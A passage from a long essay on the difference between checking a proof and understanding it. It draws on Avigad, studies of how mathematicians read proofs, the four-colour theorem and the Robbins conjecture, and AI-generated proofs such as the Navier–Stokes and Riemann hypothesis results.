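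Two episodes recalled by the person whose conduct was in dispute cannot establish a general rule. Thurston himself says mathematicians also moved out of foliations because he had left them little credit to win. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn praised his account but said he had steered the discussion away from honest labelling of what authors have proved and from the goal of a proof in the written record. They had a point, since a mathematician who cannot ask the experts in person has to rely on what they wrote. Thurston also acknowledges that people sometimes want an accepted result only so they can quote it.

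### Avigad on understanding as ability

Thurston says little about what understanding is, beyond calling it individual and hard to describe. Avigad (2026) tries to say more in *Mathematical Understanding*. He starts from the fact that mathematicians often publish new proofs of theorems they already know to be true. If proofs served only to establish truth, one proof of each theorem would be enough.

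His example is the theorem that if two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 7² + 4². The short proof is a calculation:

(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

Anyone who remembers school algebra can multiply out both sides and see that they agree, but the calculation doesn't show where the expressions on the right came from.

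Avigad's alternative proof uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is a square root of −1. Multiplying *a* + *bi* by its mirror image *a* − *bi* gives *a*² + *b*², which mathematicians call the norm of *a* + *bi*. A number is therefore a sum of two squares exactly when it is a norm. The rules of arithmetic are the same for *i* and −*i*, so the mirror image of a product is the product of the mirror images. The norm of a product is then the product of the norms, and the theorem follows immediately. The proof also shows where the mysterious expressions *ac* − *bd* and *ad* + *bc* come from, since (*a* + *bi*)(*c* + *di*) = (*ac* − *bd*) + (*ad* + *bc*)*i*.

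A reader can also reuse the second proof. If a square root of −2 replaces *i*, the norm becomes *a*² + 2*b*², and the same argument shows that the product of two numbers of this form also has this form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4².

Avigad then turns to how people talk about understanding. If a teacher says that a student understands complex analysis and someone asks what she means, she will describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems he can apply. Similarly, when historians call Bernhard Riemann's work on the zeta function an advance in understanding, they point to what it allowed others to do, including proving the prime number theorem in 1896. Avigad concludes that understanding consists of the abilities that let someone reason successfully. He treats knowledge as the definitions, theorems and proofs that a person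 has at a given moment, and understanding as what enables the person to use them and add to them.

One objection is that abilities are only outward signs of understanding, since a well-drilled student might solve the standard problems and understand nothing. Avigad answers that he means the mental representations and processes behind the behaviour, and that these are best described in terms of abilities. He accepts that the abilities involved in understanding a concept are vague and depend on context, because ordinary talk about understanding is vague in the same way. His account therefore has no fixed line between drill and understanding, although unfamiliar problems would usually reveal that a student had only been drilled.

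Avigad also holds that a theory of understanding need not explain how the abilities arise, whether in a brain, a neural network or a community. On his account, a machine could understand a proof. Counting a result as understood only if living people understand it is therefore a choice about whose understanding matters.

### Hard cases

A reader can justify every line of a proof and still not see the idea. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people also want to know why the steps come in one order and not another. Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris, whose work Avigad cites, say that such a reader has not seen how the proof carries out a plan. By the definition, she does not yet understand the result, because she cannot explain the choice of steps or use the idea elsewhere. She is still better off than someone who knows only that a proof assistant accepted the code, because she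 can say where each assumption enters.

People who use a theorem correctly without knowing its proof are harder to classify. Someone who has only the formula for odd numbers can work out at once that the first fifty add up to 2,500, and can use the formula to solve new problems. But the definition requires using the result's *ideas*, and the idea here is the border, which does not appear in the formula. Avigad treats theorems and proofs as separate things that a person can understand. Someone using the formula may fully understand the theorem's statement and when it applies without knowing why it is true. Most mathematicians are in this position with many of the theorems they cite.

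A person can also have the right idea and get the details wrong. If Ben miscounts a border but corrects himself as soon as Ada objects, we would still say he understands. Wiles's flawed 1993 proof of Fermat's last theorem is a more serious case. Thurston reported that year that the proof's main ideas had quickly convinced experts it was basically correct, long before anyone could check the details. Until Wiles repaired the flaw, the experts understood a strategy for proving the theorem but not why the theorem holds, because the argument they had grasped did not establish it. They also could not tell from their confidence whether a repair existed. This is a good reason to count a result as understood only after someone has verified it.

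### Agreed and disputed parts of the definition

Philosophers on all sides of these disputes accept that a person can know a theorem is true without understanding why. They also widely agree that someone who can only recite an explanation does not understand it, and that such a person lacks some ability to reason with it. Avigad believes that understanding consists of such abilities, while Khalifa believes that they come with knowing enough of the explanation. Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding is compatible with luck or falsehood, and whether one person can pass it to another by telling them.

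Few of these disagreements affect whether a machine-written theorem counts as understood. Verification excludes false theorems, and neither Khalifa nor Avigad would say that someone understands a theorem if they know only that the checker accepted its proof. The answer depends much more on how much ability we require. A field may have many people who understand a given result if outlining the proof is enough, but very few if they must also be able to use its ideas on their own problems.

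## How people study to check and how they study to understand

A person checking a result and a person trying to understand it may read the same text, but they ask different questions and stop at different points. Researchers have used a flawed nine-line proof to study how people read mathematics. The theorem is that infinitely many prime numbers leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. The fifth line of the proof contains the false claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because it leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor is 3.

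A checker who finds the error in the fifth line can stop reading. The theorem is true, but this argument doesn't prove it, and the last four lines can't change that. If the fifth line had been right, the checker would have had to read to the end, because one wrong step invalidates a proof. In either case, the checker is left with only a verdict on whether the proof is correct.

When the checker stops, someone who wants to understand still has to ask why anyone would believe the fifth line. People would probably believe it because the matching claim about remainder 3 is true. Every odd prime leaves remainder 1 or 3, and any product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1. So a number that leaves remainder 3 must have at least one prime factor that leaves remainder 3.

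This is enough to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. If there were only finitely many, one could multiply them together, multiply the result by 4 and subtract 1. The answer would leave remainder 3, so one of those primes would have to divide it. But it would also be one less than a multiple of each of them, so none of them could. The method fails for remainder 1, because a number that leaves remainder 1 can be a product of primes that all leave remainder 3, as 9 is 3 times 3.

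A reader who has seen this knows something about a whole family of theorems. She could then ask what happens with divisors other than 4, and the text contains no criterion for when she has asked enough.

### Why mathematicians read proofs

Mathematicians say they read published proofs mainly for ideas. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejía-Ramos, 2011) reports interviews with nine successful researchers at one American university. All nine said they looked for ideas to use in their own work. Six said they sometimes read to check whether a proof was correct, though some of them may have been thinking of papers they refereed. Two said they did not read published proofs for that purpose, and one of these two assumes that a proof in a journal is correct.

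Another recalled that he and others had struggled to find bounds for certain approximation techniques until someone noticed that a particular differential equation would provide them. This idea also made several other problems easier. If he had learned only that the new proof was correct, he would have gained the theorem but not the idea that helped with the other problems.

None of the nine thought that following each step was enough to understand a proof. Some of their work goes beyond what checking correctness would require. When one of them is stuck, he keeps two columns of notes, following the proof in one and trying its technique on a special case in the other. Another spent a long time removing unneeded assumptions from a technical lemma.

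The results of a later survey of 118 mathematicians at leading American departments, *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014), largely matched those of the interviews. But both studies covered proofs that referees had already read. The professor who trusts journals can skip checking because other people have done it, but most machine-written proofs have not been checked by anyone when they first appear.

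### Where readers look

Interviews show only what people say about their reading. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, instead recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University as they judged whether six short proofs, including the nine-line proof about primes, were valid.

The students and mathematicians did not differ significantly in total reading time. The students spent 55% of their time on formulae and the mathematicians 45%, which left the mathematicians more time for the words, where most of the logic is. The mathematicians' eyes also moved between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the proof about primes, they did this especially where the text did not explain why one line followed from the one before. They were probably working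 out the missing reasons, though eye-tracking cannot show what readers are thinking.

This experiment covered only checking. *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) examined reading for understanding. Ten mathematicians each chose a research paper they had been planning to read, and read it as if preparing to write a short review for colleagues. They took between 17 and 65 minutes. Five worked through the paper roughly in order, and three reread certain sections. One got stuck in the introduction, and another seems to have spent much of the session writing notes.

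None of the ten mathematicians skimmed the paper first. In the survey, however, 92% of respondents had agreed that it was "not uncommon" for them to skim a proof for its main ideas before reading it line by line. They may not always do so, but even if every mathematician skimmed one paper in four, the chance of finding no skimming among ten would be under 6%. Inglis and Alcock recorded readings that lasted up to an hour, and they suggest that mathematicians may call this kind of reading "skimming". Weber and Mejía-Ramos had earlier reanalysed the 2012 data and reported finding skimming in it. Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* that the reanalysis rested on an invalid assumption.

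In another experiment, experts and novices read one proof to understand it and another to judge whether it was valid, and their eye movements hardly differed between the two tasks. With short proofs, at least, people seem to look at the same lines whichever aim they have, but they may ask different questions about them. Someone checking a proof wants to know whether each line follows, and someone trying to understand it also wants to know why the author needed that line.

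### Code review at Microsoft

Programmers mix the two aims every day in code review, the usual practice of having a colleague read a change before it goes into a shared program. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird (2013) studied this practice at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*. They interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 comments from 200 reviews.

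Managers and programmers expected code reviews mainly to find defects. But only about one comment in eight was about a defect, and most of those were about small logic errors. Reviewers more often suggested improvements, such as making the code easier to read. Reviews also kept people informed about their colleagues' work.

The comments can't be used to work out how many defects the reviewers missed, because nobody knew how many the code contained. They are also a poor measure of learning, since a reviewer who learns something has no reason to comment on it. Serious defects may have been rare in the comments because finding them requires understanding the change, whereas a reviewer can spot a badly chosen name without knowing what the change is for. In the interviews, developers said that understanding the change was the hardest part of a review, and survey respondents thought that finding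 defects took more understanding than achieving most other benefits of a review.

### How to score a check

Testers need material whose errors they already know to find out how good a checker is. The share of those errors that the checker notices estimates *checker sensitivity*, the probability of noticing an error when there is one.

All the mathematicians in the 2012 experiment rejected the proof about primes. Only 55% of the students did, which is little better than chance. But only a dozen mathematicians were tested, so by the same arithmetic as for a sample of results with no errors found, mathematicians could plausibly miss an error like this about a fifth of the time. They would probably miss more in a long research paper.

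A checker also has to accept sound work, since anyone could catch every error by rejecting everything. This is harder to score because experts disagree about what is sound. Five of the 12 mathematicians rejected a proof that earlier researchers had presented as genuine. The 12 split six to six on a proof that derived the integral of 1/*x* from the formula for the integral of *x*ᵏ by letting *k* approach −1. One of them was willing to bet that the argument worked, but complained that she couldn't tell how its author had defined the exponential function and the logarithm. Before testers can score anyone's verdict, they therefore have to decide how much a proof may leave out.

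### Michie's criterion

Testers measure understanding by giving people something new to do, because understanding produces no verdict that can be compared with a known answer. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed such a test in 1988 for what machines learn. His weak criterion requires only that a machine's performance improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires the machine to express what it has learned in explicit symbols. The "ultra-strong" criterion adds that people must be able to use what the machine expresses to improve their own performance.

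In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Stephen Muggleton and colleagues turned the ultra-strong criterion into an experiment. Participants could not work out a certain relation from a set of examples, but they could apply it correctly when they saw the definition a computer program had derived from examples.

Another experiment in the same paper showed that people found definitions harder to use when they contained invented concepts with arbitrary labels. Programs of this kind can invent an intermediate concept and label it arbitrarily. For example, a program might define a grandparent as a *p1* of a *p1*, where *p1* covers mothers and fathers. Changing the label to "parent" would not change the logic.

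A machine's explanation can also hinder learning. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021), Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues reported that people learning a simple game did better with a machine-learned explanation if it was easy enough to work through in their heads. If it was too complex, they did worse than people who had no explanation.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

Chess offered a harder test, because the learners were already among the best players in the world. AlphaZero, a system Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not.

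The researchers defined a concept as a pattern in AlphaZero's internal activity. They tested whether another AI system could learn each concept, to check that it carried useful information, and compared AlphaZero's games with human ones to check that it was new. They then chose positions where the concept was especially prominent.

Four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. Next they studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally they tried new positions that involved the same concepts. All four did better than they had at the start. Since the concepts had no names, the grandmasters had to learn them from examples.

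The study compared each player's score only with that player's own earlier score, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Four players are also too few to show how much others would gain. Because the score depended on moves, a player could do well without being able to say what the concept was.

Since that study appeared in a journal in 2025, a newer experiment has suggested that this last worry is justified. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Highlighting on each graph indicated, with varying accuracy, which part the AI had used. The participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more. In an exploratory analysis, Baer and colleagues found that some people predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern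 when asked what the AI was using. Even when the highlighting was entirely correct, only some participants did much better than chance.

General-purpose models can now write explanations in prose, which AlphaZero could not. Michie's criterion applies to them too. A reader may find an explanation clear but do no better on the next problem.

### Comprehension tests for proofs

Comprehension tests for proofs use several kinds of task because one kind alone can mislead. In 2012 Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues proposed seven kinds of question for university students. Three are about details, such as what a term means or why a line follows. The other four ask the student to summarise the proof, divide it into parts, illustrate it with an example, or apply its method elsewhere.

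Someone studying the proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 might ask about a detail, such as why one subtracts 1 at the end. They might also ask about the method, such as whether it works for primes that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, or remainder 4 when divided by 5.

The same argument works for primes that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. Every prime except 3 leaves remainder 1 or 2, and a product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1, so a number that leaves remainder 2 must have a prime factor that does too. The argument fails for remainder 4 on division by 5, because 14 leaves remainder 4 but its prime factors, 2 and 7, both leave remainder 2. A student who has checked every line of the original proof can probably explain why 1 is subtracted, but may not know how to start on the other divisors.

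An examiner must already understand the proof to write such questions. That is not a problem in a university course, but it rules out this kind of test for a new machine-written proof that nobody has studied.

### Tao's talk test

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) suggests a test that needs no examiner of this kind. He proposes that before a result is published, its authors should show that they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it that is correct and credits the right sources. In a keynote at Stanford, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, he added that the speaker should take questions from the audience.

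The audience's questions matter most, because a speaker who has memorised a talk, or had an AI model write it, cannot know in advance that someone will ask why the proof needs a certain assumption. Specialists can ask good questions about a proof they have never read, because they know what usually goes wrong in their field.

The test has weaknesses too. A speaker can answer questions about a proof without having used its ideas on a new problem, so the talk tests only part of understanding. A polite or poorly prepared audience may let a vague answer pass. There is also no agreed pass mark, and two groups of specialists might well judge the same speaker differently.

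Tao describes a website for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, where people post AI-written solutions. Several have admitted that they are not qualified to vouch for what they posted. At the time of the keynote, about twenty solutions were waiting there from people who said they had no time to check or explain them.

### Why people overrate their understanding

Asking people whether they understand would be quicker, but they can overestimate their understanding. In the first experiment in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked graduate students at Yale to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. On average, the students rated their understanding lower after writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work.

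In later experiments, people were much better at judging how well they knew facts, such as the names of capital cities, or the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil gave several reasons for the difference. When people can see the parts of a device, they may think they already know things they would have to work out by looking at it. People also rarely have to give a full explanation, so they rarely discover the gaps in their understanding. And it is hard to tell when an explanation is complete, whereas people notice at once if they can't name a capital.

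All these reasons seem to apply to a mathematician reading a proof. She can see how each line follows while she is looking at it, and she may not find out how little of the proof she could reconstruct until she puts it away.

People's reports of how they study are also unreliable. One mathematician in the 2012 eye-tracking experiment said afterwards that she would typically scan a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed that she had not. *How Do We Read Formal Claims?*, a study of 34 students, found that the students' own accounts did not identify what was associated with good results on tests of formal reasoning.

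Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the explanations they had seen were fully correct. If this holds more widely, self-ratings are unreliable when an explanation contains errors, which is when readers most need a warning. For example, a mathematician whose AI model has given her a subtly wrong explanation could not rely on feeling confused to alert her.

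### Scholze's proof and the people who checked it

Checking can lead to understanding, as the mathematician Peter Scholze discovered. He and Dustin Clausen had proved a theorem on which their new approach to analysis depended. Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof and still had small doubts about it, partly because he suspected that nobody else had gone through the details. In December 2020 he used a post on Buzzard's blog to challenge people to formalise the theorem in Lean. Volunteers led by Johan Commelin finished the part that worried him most within about six months, and the rest by July 2022.

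Scholze had written a correct proof without fully understanding why his theorem was true. He had not understood why the argument had to leave the real numbers for a more complicated number system. In June 2021 he wrote that he had learned what makes the proof work. The volunteers needed a standard lemma whose proof uses convex geometry, the study of shapes that contain the straight line between any two of their points. Seeing this, he realised that the key step turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers.

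He learned this because people had to work through every step, and he followed what they needed and why. He could not have learned it from Lean's verdict. When an AI model writes the formal code, as it did for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, nobody has to do that work. The verdict is just as reliable, but nobody asks awkward questions along the way, as Commelin did.

Joseph Myers made a related point about Mathlib in *Discussion* (2025), an online thread that Buzzard started. People who build up part of the library learn why its definitions take the form they do and which alternatives work badly. An AI system might write a thousand proofs from awkward definitions and tidy up each one without any person finding out that the definitions needed changing.

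Understanding can also help with checking. One professor Weber and Mejía-Ramos interviewed said he doesn't always follow every step of a proof, even as a referee. He considers whether the theorem is likely to be true, finds the main idea and judges whether it will work. If he decides it will, he thinks the details probably will too. This is a quick way to reject a hopeless strategy, but it can miss a flaw in the details, like the one in Wiles's 1993 proof.

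### Whether text that is easy to check is easy to understand

A proof is easiest to check when it spells out every step, as Lean code does. But a reader who wants the main idea has to find it among thousands of steps that look equally important. Tao imagines a million lines of tangled Lean code that prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. He says people would learn nothing from the code except that the classification is true.

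Ordinary prose can have the same fault. Tao describes a GPT model's correct ten-page solution to an Erdős problem. One of its key lemmas is Mertens's theorem, a standard result about prime numbers, but the solution proves the theorem without naming it. A checker can follow the proof and move on, but someone who wants to understand the solution will think the lemma is new and important, when it is a small and familiar ingredient.

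Tao also thinks that a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. AI-written text may present the hard steps as smoothly as the routine ones, which makes it "easy to read and hard to learn from". Tao recalls that when he was young, he learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's papers. The same papers were presumably too hard for some other readers, and a few sentences about which steps are hard might have helped both them and Tao.

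In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that a proof is easier to understand if it is short when written in terms of a shared library of definitions and theorems. A computer could measure this length. The proposal fits the Erdős solution, which would have been shorter if it had cited Mertens's theorem.

It fits less well with Avigad's two proofs about sums of two squares, where the one-line calculation explains less than the longer proof with complex numbers. Letovsky could reply that the longer proof also shrinks to about a line if the library already contains the facts about complex numbers. Even then, the two proofs would be about equally short, and their length would not show which one explains the theorem better.

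Mathematicians may be better than any formula at judging how well a proof explains. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of the same proposition, and found that they agreed very closely about which ones explained it well. However, this does not establish that other people would learn more from the proofs the mathematicians preferred.

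The final text leaves out some of what helps readers. In Buzzard's thread, Tao said that when he used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves programs by trial and error, the records of its intermediate attempts were in some ways more interesting than the final results. Timothy Chow, another mathematician, warned that recording every failed attempt can make a paper harder to follow.

Emily Riehl, a mathematician who works with proof assistants, proposed in the same thread that authors should formalise their most delicate arguments in a supplement. They could then devote the prose to the main ideas. Each kind of reader would have a suitable text, as long as the two texts contain the same argument. For machine-written proofs, someone would have to compare the prose with the code, since Lean checks only the code.

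## Results shown to be correct before anyone understood them

When a machine can confirm a proof, people may accept a theorem before anyone can explain why it is true. The earliest famous case dates from 1976, and there were several more in 2026. In some cases people already knew the plan of the proof and lacked only the details, while in others they knew little more than that the proof had been confirmed.

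### The four-colour theorem

Appel and Haken's proof has a fairly simple plan. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. Mathematicians can assume that no more than three countries meet at any point, and they count the region outside the map as a country. A formula of Leonhard Euler's then implies that subtracting each country's number of neighbours from 6 and adding up the results always gives 12. Because this sum is positive, at least one country must have five neighbours or fewer.

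Suppose a smallest map that needs five colours contains a country with three neighbours. Merging that country with one of them gives a smaller map, which needs only four colours. When the two countries are separated again, the three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves a fourth for the country. The original map therefore needs only four colours, so a smallest five-colour map cannot contain such a country. Mathematicians call such a pattern reducible. A country with four neighbours is also reducible, by a slightly longer argument. In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he had shown the same for five neighbours, which would have proved the four-colour theorem. Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later.

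Appel and Haken used a list of nearly 1,500 larger patterns in place of the country with five neighbours. They showed, largely by hand, that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours showing that every pattern is reducible, by working through the ways of colouring the countries around it.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accept the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem have changed what they mean by a proof. Until then, he thought, a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could look over all of it and be convinced. Nobody has looked over the computer's part of this proof. People who believe it rely on evidence that the machine and its program worked, much as a physicist relies on an instrument, so their knowledge of the theorem rests partly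 on experiment. Tymoczko imagined a group of mathematicians on Mars that includes a genius called Simon. The others check his early proofs and find them good. Later he announces results too complicated to check, and they accept these because Simon says so. Tymoczko granted that people have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but he thought the appeal to computers had the same logic as the appeal to Simon.

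Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but a proof nobody can survey is still a proof. Another reply is that people understood much of this one. They knew why a finite list of patterns would settle the question and what the program did to each pattern, and other programmers could write their own version. The Martians know nothing comparable about Simon's results, so this is a good answer to the comparison with Simon. It is less satisfying to someone who wants to know why four colours are enough, because at some point the explanation is just that every pattern on the list passed.

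Later work made the theorem more certain without filling this gap. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt reported a significant error in the part Appel and Haken had done by hand, and they repaired it. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a proof of the same kind with 633 patterns. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished formalising the theorem in the proof assistant Coq, so a machine had now checked the plan as well as the cases. Mathematicians still know no proof that avoids a long computer search, but they did learn from the attempt. Moving Euler's 12 units around a map to show that some pattern must occur is now a standard method for other colouring problems.

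### The Robbins conjecture

In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three rules are enough to generate Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The first two say that order and grouping make no difference when one joins statements with "or". The third is:

not(not(*x* or *y*) or not(*x* or not *y*)) = *x*

The rule is true in ordinary logic. The left side means that "*x* or *y*" and "*x* or not *y*" both hold, which is equivalent to *x* because *y* cannot be both true and false. Robbins wanted to know whether every other law, including the rule that "not not *x*" equals *x*, follows from these three.

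Mathematicians failed to settle this for about sixty years, but Steve Winker showed that it would be enough to find two elements *c* and *d* for which "not(*c* or *d*)" equals "not *c*". In October 1996, EQP, a program William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, derived such a pair from the three rules after searching for about eight days.

Unlike the computer's part of the four-colour proof, the derivation was short enough for a person to check line by line, but it was hard to understand because its lines were long strings of nested "nots" and "ors". Louis Kauffman redrew it with nested boxes in place of the "nots", so that a reader could see which part of an expression each step changed. In 1998, about two years after the program found the derivation, Bernd Dahn published a reworked version in the *Journal of Algebra*, broken into intermediate results that people could follow.

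It helped them that the proof was short. Winker had also already explained why a pair like *c* and *d* would settle the question, so the program supplied one missing step in an argument that people had built. By the strictest standard, the proof is still not fully understood, because the elements the program found are bulky expressions, and a reader who can follow every step may not be able to say how anyone would think of them.

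### The Navier–Stokes proof

Mathematicians accepted OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within two weeks, mainly because its Lean code compiled. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says there seems to be a consensus that the proof is correct. That judgment applies to the formal theorem, since the written argument differs from the code in places.

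The same mathematicians had learned little from the 166-page paper. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Gómez-Serrano complained that it does not indicate which parts are important, which are routine or how the ideas fit together. He thought it could still help the field after serious rewriting.

Two weeks is a short time to judge a hard proof. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another of the Millennium problems, in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians took until about 2006 to write out complete accounts. Perelman's readers became sure that he was right by working through his ideas, and could then explain the proof. The Navier–Stokes proof was checked in Lean at the start, so nobody had to work through the paper to know that it was correct.

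The mathematicians also had some understanding of the problem. According to NPR, they had been looking for scenarios in which the equations break down, and Martin Hairer, another specialist, recalled that people generally expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on such a scenario with Alpöge, using AI tools, and hurriedly published their preliminary results after OpenAI's announcement. He was unhappy with the writing but said that the introduction, at least, contained all the key ideas.

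Readers may therefore learn from a different text how the equations break down. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a solution that the newsletter Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. Their solution got little attention because Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on the same day.

### OpenAI's October release

The collection shrank from 722 manuscripts to 719 when OpenAI removed three on 7 October, the day after the release, because someone had found a sign error in a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). All three withdrawals may stem from that one error. Understanding AI gives a figure of 706 significant results but does not explain it. Each of the 372 groups, or families, can contain a main result along with companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI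 Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions and 100 partial ones. The remaining 38 or so results are neither.

Lean had verified the main results of about 42% of the families, and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain problems. No proof assistant can verify how a proof was found. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said claims that a single agent solved a problem in one go should count as unverified until other people can run the model. OpenAI released the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so anyone who wants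 to know how the model found the other proofs has to guess from the finished text.

One of the best-studied results concerns the Riemann zeta function. The values of *s* at which this function is zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. All the zeros whose position was in doubt have a real part between 0 and 1, and they lie symmetrically around 1/2. According to the Riemann hypothesis, they all have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the result rules out a quarter of the strip between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a sliver whose width shrinks towards zero farther along the strip.

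The result shows that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted value by at most roughly *x* to the power 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to roughly the square root of *x*. If *x* is 10²⁴, the two limits are around 10²¹ and 10¹².

Specialists could quickly relate this result to existing work. OpenAI had a person edit the paper for readability, and the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison work together. Two days after the release, the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote on his blog that nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without proving the whole Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues quote him alongside another commentator who found little that was original in the proof. Judging originality requires some idea of what the argument does, so almost from the start people understood something about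 this proof beyond whether it was correct.

Within weeks, others were building on the October results. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026), a paper on a separate problem, lists several such projects. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich developed a direct Lean proof of a weaker bound, with 11/12 in place of 7/8. Two other contributors formalised improvements to the 7/8 bound. Someone named Murphy used OpenAI's formalised result in Lean proofs about class numbers, which measure how far certain number systems are from having unique factorisation. Harald Schilly reused parts of OpenAI's arguments about sets of distances.

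These projects vary in how strongly they show understanding. Murphy needed only the theorem, not its proof. Improving a bound requires changing the argument, so a published improvement used to be a good sign that its author understood the original. It is weaker evidence now that an AI model can make some or all of the changes. Answering an audience's questions, as in Tao's talk test, would be stronger evidence.

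Alpöge's proof made the 7/8 bound obsolete 45 days after the bound's release by showing that all of these zeros are at 1/2. People no longer needed the October theorem as a fact, but those who had learned how it made the two methods compatible could still use that elsewhere.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathlib's formal version of the Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes the negative even numbers because mathematicians already knew about those zeros, and 1 because the function has no proper value there. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of a larger project on such functions, sixteen months before anyone had a proof to test against it.

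Within a day of the release, independent checkers had compiled all the files without errors. Two comparison tools also found that the final theorem was Mathlib's own version, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an added axiom that assumes the result.

Sutherland also ran the proof through checkers that other programmers had written independently of Lean's. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one of them, nanoda, accepted it in under 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in a little over three. In a third checker, lean4lean, five files initially hit a limit on computing steps but passed after he raised it. According to a joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, quoted in Mint, con-leche and a sister program have been formally proved unable to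 accept an incorrect proof, and the checkers worked on an inert copy of the argument in case the original files contained malicious code.

The verified theorems also cover Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes split by remainder, for example between those that leave 1 and those that leave 3 when divided by 4. The theorems do not cover the much wider families for which mathematicians expect similar statements to hold.

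Some of the benefit came just from knowing that the proof was correct. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis or its version for Dirichlet *L*-functions. For instance, a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller devised in 1976 is always right if the version for Dirichlet *L*-functions is true. On 21 November, mathematicians could drop the assumption from such theorems, even if they knew nothing about the proof.

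#### What Alpöge understood

Alpöge had little time to digest the proof. He says that he and Claude began working on it in earnest on 6 October. By his timeline, the breakthrough came on 15 November, when they combined several methods, and they had the version for Dirichlet *L*-functions the next day. He released the code four days later.

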